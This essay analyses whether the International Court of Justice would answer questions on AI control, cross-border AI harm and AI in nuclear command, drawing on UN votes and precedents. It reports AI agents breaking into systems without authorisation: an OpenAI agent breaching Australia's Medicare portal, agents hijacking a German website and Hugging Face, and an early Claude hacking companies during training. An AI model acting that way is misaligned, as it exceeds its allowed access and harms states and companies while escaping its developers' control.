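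The judges mostly use their freedom to decide how much to say in an opinion. In May 2026 the International Court of Justice found that the ILO treaty protects the right to strike, but it did not determine the content of that right, its scope or the conditions for using it. In the October 2025 case it identified Israel's obligations without ruling on whether Israel had violated them. A government that wants to limit the damage from an unwelcome question therefore has more to gain by arguing for a narrow answer than by asking the Court to refuse. This has a drawback for the Court, because judges can leave a difficult point out of an opinion with very little explanation, while a refusal needs a reasoned decision and a recorded vote.

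## Whether the same objections would meet a question about AI development

No state, UN body or campaign appears to have proposed asking the Court for an advisory opinion on AI. The closest proposal is an academic one about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision each time. In *Autonomous weapons*, an article in a University of Aberdeen postgraduate journal, Jaymanne (2025) argued that the Court should rule on the legality of these weapons, in a lawsuit or an advisory opinion, before they replace human soldiers entirely. Jaymanne doubted, for example, that targeting software would detect when civilians who had joined the fighting stopped and so regained their protection from attack. Jaymanne was not optimistic about getting a definite answer, given the Court's record on nuclear weapons.

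Other lawyers have worked on related problems. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argued that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (Opinio Juris, 2025) uses a different court, the International Criminal Court, as a model for enforcing a future treaty.

Anyone predicting how governments would respond to a request therefore has to rely on their votes and statements on related subjects, and on how the Court has treated similar objections.

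### Three questions the Assembly might ask

The objections would depend heavily on the question. Three possible questions cover much of the range:

- The control question: is it in any circumstance lawful to develop AI that is beyond human control?
- The harm question: what must states do to prevent serious cross-border harm from AI developed on their territory?
- The nuclear command question: what law governs the use of AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons?

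The control question follows the form of the 1994 request, and the harm question is closer to the climate request. The nuclear command question concerns one application of AI.

The Court would almost certainly have jurisdiction over all three, because each concerns what the law permits or requires. A request from a specialised agency would be riskier. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, organises a yearly UN conference on AI, but a broad question from it could fail for the same reason the WHO's did.

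### How governments have voted on AI

The table lists five UN votes on AI. The figures come from the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), United Nations press releases, the voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), and EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

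| Year and body | Subject | For–against–abstentions | Positions of major powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, First Committee | Autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | Russia and India against, China abstaining |
| 2024, First Committee | Military AI | 165–2–6 | Russia against |
| 2025, General Assembly | Military AI | 167–5–5 | United States and Russia against |
| 2025, General Assembly | AI in nuclear command systems | 118–9–44 | All nuclear-weapon states against or abstaining |
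| 2026, Second Committee | UN role in civilian AI | 79–57–47 | Russia the sponsor, United States against |

The American position has changed the most. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024) records that the Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI by consensus in March 2024. Later that year, only Russia and North Korea voted against a First Committee text on military AI, according to the United Nations. The United States voted against the new version a year later, although the text mainly arranged for informal exchanges between states. The American delegation said it risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

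Russia has consistently opposed UN texts on autonomous weapons and military AI, but in November 2026 it introduced the draft on the UN's role in non-military AI. China's position is less clear, since it abstained on autonomous weapons in 2023 but was not among the states that opposed or abstained on military AI in 2024 and 2025.

A request to the Court would probably attract fewer votes than the first three texts in the table. Asking judges to rule on what the United States, China and Russia may do is a much more hostile act than supporting informal talks, which has few consequences for a government. The 1994 request won only 78 votes, even though the Assembly had passed resolutions against nuclear weapons for decades. However, a simple majority would be enough.

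The United States would be most likely to ask the Court to refuse. Unlike in the climate case, it would almost certainly vote against the request and would then be free to object. The other great powers are less predictable. Russia criticised the Assembly's question in 1995 without asking the Court to refuse it. China did not take part in the nuclear case but has since joined several advisory proceedings, including those on Kosovo and climate change.

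### The Medicare breach and the harm question

In 1995 the United Kingdom could say that no particular use or threat of nuclear weapons had prompted the question. It would be harder for a state to call the harm question hypothetical, because AI agents have already broken into computer systems in other countries.

In June 2026 an AI agent built by OpenAI, an American company, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Nobody had instructed or authorised the agent to breach the portal, and OpenAI described the breach as "misaligned model activity", according to *Two nodes of interaction between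 AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! post by the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem.

If Australia asked whether the United States had broken international law, the judges would first have to decide whether the breach violated any of Australia's rights. Van Benthem describes two ways of violating a state's sovereignty: infringing its territorial integrity and interfering with functions that belong to governments. Running public health insurance may well be such a function, but an agent that gets into a database without disrupting the service may not have interfered with that function. Governments also disagree about whether respect for sovereignty is a binding rule of its own in cyberspace, and the United Kingdom has said it is not.

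Next, the judges would have to connect the breach to the United States. The need to do so is a major difference from nuclear weapons, which belong to governments. A private company's acts count as a state's own only in special cases, such as when the company follows the state's instructions, and nothing suggests such a case here. Australia would have to argue that the United States had failed to prevent the breach. It could cite the Court's 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case, which concerned British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court held that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

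The word "knowingly" would then matter a great deal. OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that spring, but this became public only in September. The best-known incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, took place in July. The American government may therefore have had little warning in June, but it could not claim that about a similar breach in 2027.

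An advisory opinion could clarify most of the law in this example without deciding who was at fault. The judges could say:

- whether the duty to prevent harm covers AI agents that act against their developers' wishes
- whether a violation requires intent, which van Benthem identifies as an open question
- whether a state must make companies report such incidents, and must then warn the state affected

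The third point would have mattered to Australia, which heard about the breach some three months late.

The case also has drawbacks for a sponsor. The harm question concerns "serious" harm, and the Australian prime minister had called the direct effects minor. If the request named the incident, the United States could argue that the Court was being used to settle a dispute between two states without American consent. A sponsor would do better to ask about the general duty and let governments mention the Medicare breach in their statements.

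The objection about abstraction would therefore probably fail against the harm question. The climate opinion is a close precedent, because in it the Court set out general duties without judging any particular state. Hofbauer (2023), in *Not Just a Participation Trophy*, raised the possibility that advisory opinions suit such public interests better than lawsuits, whose procedure centers on the parties and their individual interests.

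### What "beyond human control" would mean

The control question is much more vulnerable to the same objection. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could describe a nuclear weapon in one sentence, as an explosive device whose energy comes from the fusion or fission of the atom. Everyone knew which weapons the Assembly meant, even if they disagreed about the law.

There is no such agreement about what "AI beyond human control" means. The phrase could refer to a system that nobody can shut down, and no developer has disclosed one. It could also refer to a system that acts without human approval at each step, which describes many ordinary AI agents and some armed drones. Or it could cover any system that departs from its instructions for a while, as the agent in the Medicare case did. Banning the first kind would have little immediate effect, but banning the second would outlaw much of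 the software industry.

"Develop" is also harder to define than "threat or use". The 1994 request at least concerned deliberate acts, whereas a researcher might build an uncontrollable system without intending to or knowing it.

The United States would certainly raise these points, and governments that want AI rules might agree with some of them. The Court could answer, as it did in 1996, that the real objective of the question was clear. That answer would be less convincing for a question about AI, because the sponsors might disagree about what they were asking.

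Developing AI has caused harm in a way that designing a nuclear weapon does not. Van Benthem notes that an early version of Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, hacked three companies during training. The closest nuclear equivalent is a test explosion. In 1973, while considering an Australian lawsuit, the Court ordered France to avoid nuclear tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. Judges can therefore deal with damage that occurs before a technology is ready for use. But other governments could measure the French tests, whereas a company may be the only one to know what happened during a training run.

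### AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons

The nuclear command question has the clearest subject, but its facts are the hardest to obtain. Nuclear powers keep the details of their command systems secret, and it matters whether AI only helps to detect incoming missiles, recommends a response or could launch one. The five nuclear-weapon states would probably all call the question speculative while withholding the information that would make it less speculative. The same problem arose in the 1996 case.

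The rules on distinction and proportionality require judgements about targets and civilian losses, and the Court could still consider whether a commander may leave those judgements to a machine. It would not need to know how any country's software works. Jaymanne observed that a nuclear warhead could become a component of an autonomous weapon, so the two subjects already overlap.

The Court did not decide whether a nuclear strike could be lawful in extreme self-defence. This would cause more trouble than the secrecy, because that is when a government would be most likely to rely on automated warnings and have only minutes to decide. If the judges do not know whether a human leader may lawfully order the strike, they can say little about whether a machine may help to choose it. They could at least hold that AI does not relax any rule that applies to the leader.

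### What the Assembly could do with an answer

An objecting state would probably say that the Assembly did not need an opinion because other bodies were dealing with AI. The United States used similar reasoning about trade in November 2026, when it told the Second Committee that trade discussions belonged in forums such as the World Trade Organization rather than the Assembly, EconoTimes reported.

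The Court would predictably reply that this is for the Assembly to decide. Even if the judges wanted a connection with the Assembly's own work, as some judges did in the Kosovo case, they would find one. The Assembly has adopted resolutions on AI and has mandated an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance.

The practical value of an answer would depend on the question. Negotiators working on rules for AI companies could learn from an answer to the harm question what their governments already owe each other. If the Court answered the control question by finding no relevant prohibition, they might learn only that they had to write one.

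Judge Oda complained that the Assembly wanted the Court to endorse a conclusion the Assembly had already reached. That objection would fit the nuclear command question best. In December 2025 the Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. A judge could reasonably suspect that the Assembly wanted the Court's backing. But because the states with the weapons do not accept the demand, the Assembly would have a real reason to ask whether any part of it is already law.

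### Strategic motives and a shortage of law

Any question about AI development would look political in Washington. American companies make many of the leading models, and the Arms Control Association notes that President Trump has described AI as a race for "global dominance" that the United States must win. The American government could say that its competitors were using the Court to slow it down. If Russia sponsored the request, this suspicion would be hard to dismiss, and other governments would share it. The United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada and Japan all opposed or criticized the Russian draft in November 2026. Australia did too, only two months after it learned of the Medicare breach, though it described its objections as mainly procedural.

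Suspicions of this kind would not persuade the Court to refuse, because it does not examine the motives behind a request. They would matter more in the Assembly, so a group of small states with no AI industry would be a much better sponsor than a great power, as Vanuatu was for the climate request.

The claim that judges would have to invent the law is more serious. In 1995 the nuclear powers accepted that the law of armed conflict limited how they could use their nuclear weapons. No comparable body of rules governs the development of AI. The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Druzin and colleagues describe it as the first binding international treaty on AI risks but point out that it does not specifically address the risk of human extinction.

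They themselves try to fill the gap from existing law by relying on the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain, if waiting could lead to irreversible harm. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the right to life in human rights law, it obliges states to regulate AI.

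An objecting state could reply that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle and that scientists do not agree on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. In the climate opinion, the Court treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules rather than a duty in its own right, though that may be enough for an argument about the right to life. The judges in that case could also rely on decades of reports by the UN's climate panel. The scientific panel on AI is new, so the Court would have less agreed evidence.

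Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a duty to regulate, not a ban on development, so it helps more with the harm question than the control question. Other law is also relevant to the harm question. In 1996 the International Court of Justice recognised a general obligation on states to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states, and it built on this in the climate opinion. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign database does not damage the environment, so the Court would have to extend that obligation or rely on the broader rule from the Corfu Channel case. Judges extend principles fairly often, but the United States would call it legislation. It already rejects the Court's view that a general duty to prevent harm applies to the climate.

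The United States could also object to the control question by citing the passage on levels of armaments in the Nicaragua judgment. The passage did not help France much in 1995 because it concerned possessing weapons, while the question before the court was about using them. A question about developing AI is closer to one about possession, so the passage could support the objection better, at least for military systems.

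The law on military AI is more settled than the law on civilian AI. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) affirmed that existing international law applies to these weapons. Opponents would point out that supporters of regulation keep asking for new law. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, says in *Autonomous weapons* that "a new legally binding instrument is needed". The two positions are compatible, because general rules can cover a weapon and still leave a lot unclear. General rules also left a lot unclear about nuclear weapons, but the Court still answered the question about them.

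### The talks that an opinion might disturb

Governments are discussing AI in several forums, so a state that objected to the question could cite ongoing negotiations. It would have more trouble naming one that an advisory opinion could cause to fail.

The oldest talks, on autonomous weapons, take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres urged the parties to move towards a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states proposed starting negotiations. Instead, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*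 (Associated Press, 2026). Campaigners blamed military powers, mainly Russia and the United States, for blocking stronger language.

Some governments have already objected to discussing autonomous weapons outside Geneva. When the Assembly arranged talks in New York in 2024, opponents got them limited to two days, according to *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (Minor, 2024). They would surely object to taking the subject to the International Court of Justice. But it is difficult to argue that an advisory opinion would endanger the Geneva talks, which have gone on for more than a decade without producing a treaty. The delay also gives an argument to those who want an opinion, since the court's statement of existing law might be the only new statement of the law available for some time.

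The Secretary-General's other initiative is at an earlier stage. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to pursue it. An objecting state could argue that governments would put off difficult decisions while they waited for the Court. This is somewhat plausible, because an opinion would arrive well after his deadline. If the Assembly adopted a request in early 2027, the opinion would come in the second half of 2028 at the pace of the nuclear case, or around the middle of 2029 at the pace of the climate case. In 1995, however, governments extended the NPT and kept working on the test ban while a request was pending.

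An opinion could most plausibly affect the discussions between the United States and China. In September 2026 the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

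Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

An opinion that nuclear decisions require human judgement might worry even two governments that say they agree, because a leader can make an unwritten promise more easily when no court can turn it into a legal obligation. Lyell made much the same point about nuclear weapons in 1995 when he spoke of constructive silence. On the control question, other states would also quote China's phrase in The Hague, and China might then become more careful about what it says in talks with the United States.

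The incident channel provides a more specific argument against the harm question than anything the United Kingdom offered about disarmament in 1995. The channel is useful only if each government tells the other when an AI system has done something dangerous. If the Court held that states are legally responsible for failing to prevent such harm, a government might worry that its warning would be used as evidence against it, and so might delay the warning or leave out details.

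This is a real drawback, but it seems manageable. The judges could hold that the duty to prevent harm includes giving prompt warning, so that staying silent would put a government in a worse legal position. The two states could also agree not to use each other's warnings in legal proceedings. And secrecy is already a problem without an opinion, as the delay in the Medicare case shows.

The Court would probably not examine any of this, because it now declines to guess at an opinion's effects. A government worried about the incident channel would do better to raise that concern when arguing about what the duty should require, where the judges would at least have to consider it.

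### The case for refusing the control question

A good argument for refusing the control question would start with the objection that the Court lacks the facts to reach a judicial conclusion, the only objection the Court still tests for itself. The judges in the nuclear weapons case did not know the details of future strikes, but they knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what the weapons did. They also had a rule against attacking civilians that clearly covered some of the worst uses, so they could give a partial answer.

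The Court might be unable to give even a partial answer about AI beyond human control. The judges would have to choose a definition of such AI, and almost everything would depend on that choice. They would then have to decide how likely such a system was to cause a catastrophe, a scientific question on which experts disagree. No treaty would provide a limit on acceptable risk, so they would have to set one themselves. Defining the question and also making the rule that decides it is hard to reconcile with the judicial character that the Court says it must preserve.

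A refusal might also do less damage than a candid answer. If the judges looked for a prohibition and found none, some governments and companies would take this as permission to build such systems. They could cite the *Lotus* principle, as France did in 1995. A finding of no prohibition, before states have had time to develop rules, could also make those rules harder to develop later.

The best reply is that the Court can reformulate the Assembly's question instead of accepting it in its broadest form, and it has done so freely. *In a general manner*, a commentary published by the European Society of International Law, reports that Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf complained in the climate case that the majority had rewritten the request, which he thought concerned the consequences for particular states that had harmed more vulnerable ones. The judges could read the control question as asking whether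 a state may develop an AI system, or let a company develop one, when it has good reason to think that nobody could stop the system from seriously harming other countries.

The Court could answer that question without knowing whether such a system will ever exist, because a duty to prevent harm always concerns events that have not happened yet. Without knowing whether a dam above a foreign town will burst, a judge can say that a state must inspect it, and that the inspection must be stricter if a failure would kill everyone below. The incidents of 2026 also give the judges some evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, if only briefly. To reduce the danger that others would read silence as permission, the Court could state expressly that it had found no specific ban and that the duty to prevent harm still applied.

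The reply is good enough to defeat a request that the Court refuse to answer, and the Court's record suggests that most of the judges would accept it. But it succeeds by turning the control question into something very close to the harm question. The question would lose the words "in any circumstance" and the prospect of a ruling that development itself is unlawful. That prospect is presumably why a sponsor would have chosen the control question. A state that wanted a usable answer would have good reason to ask the harm question from the start.
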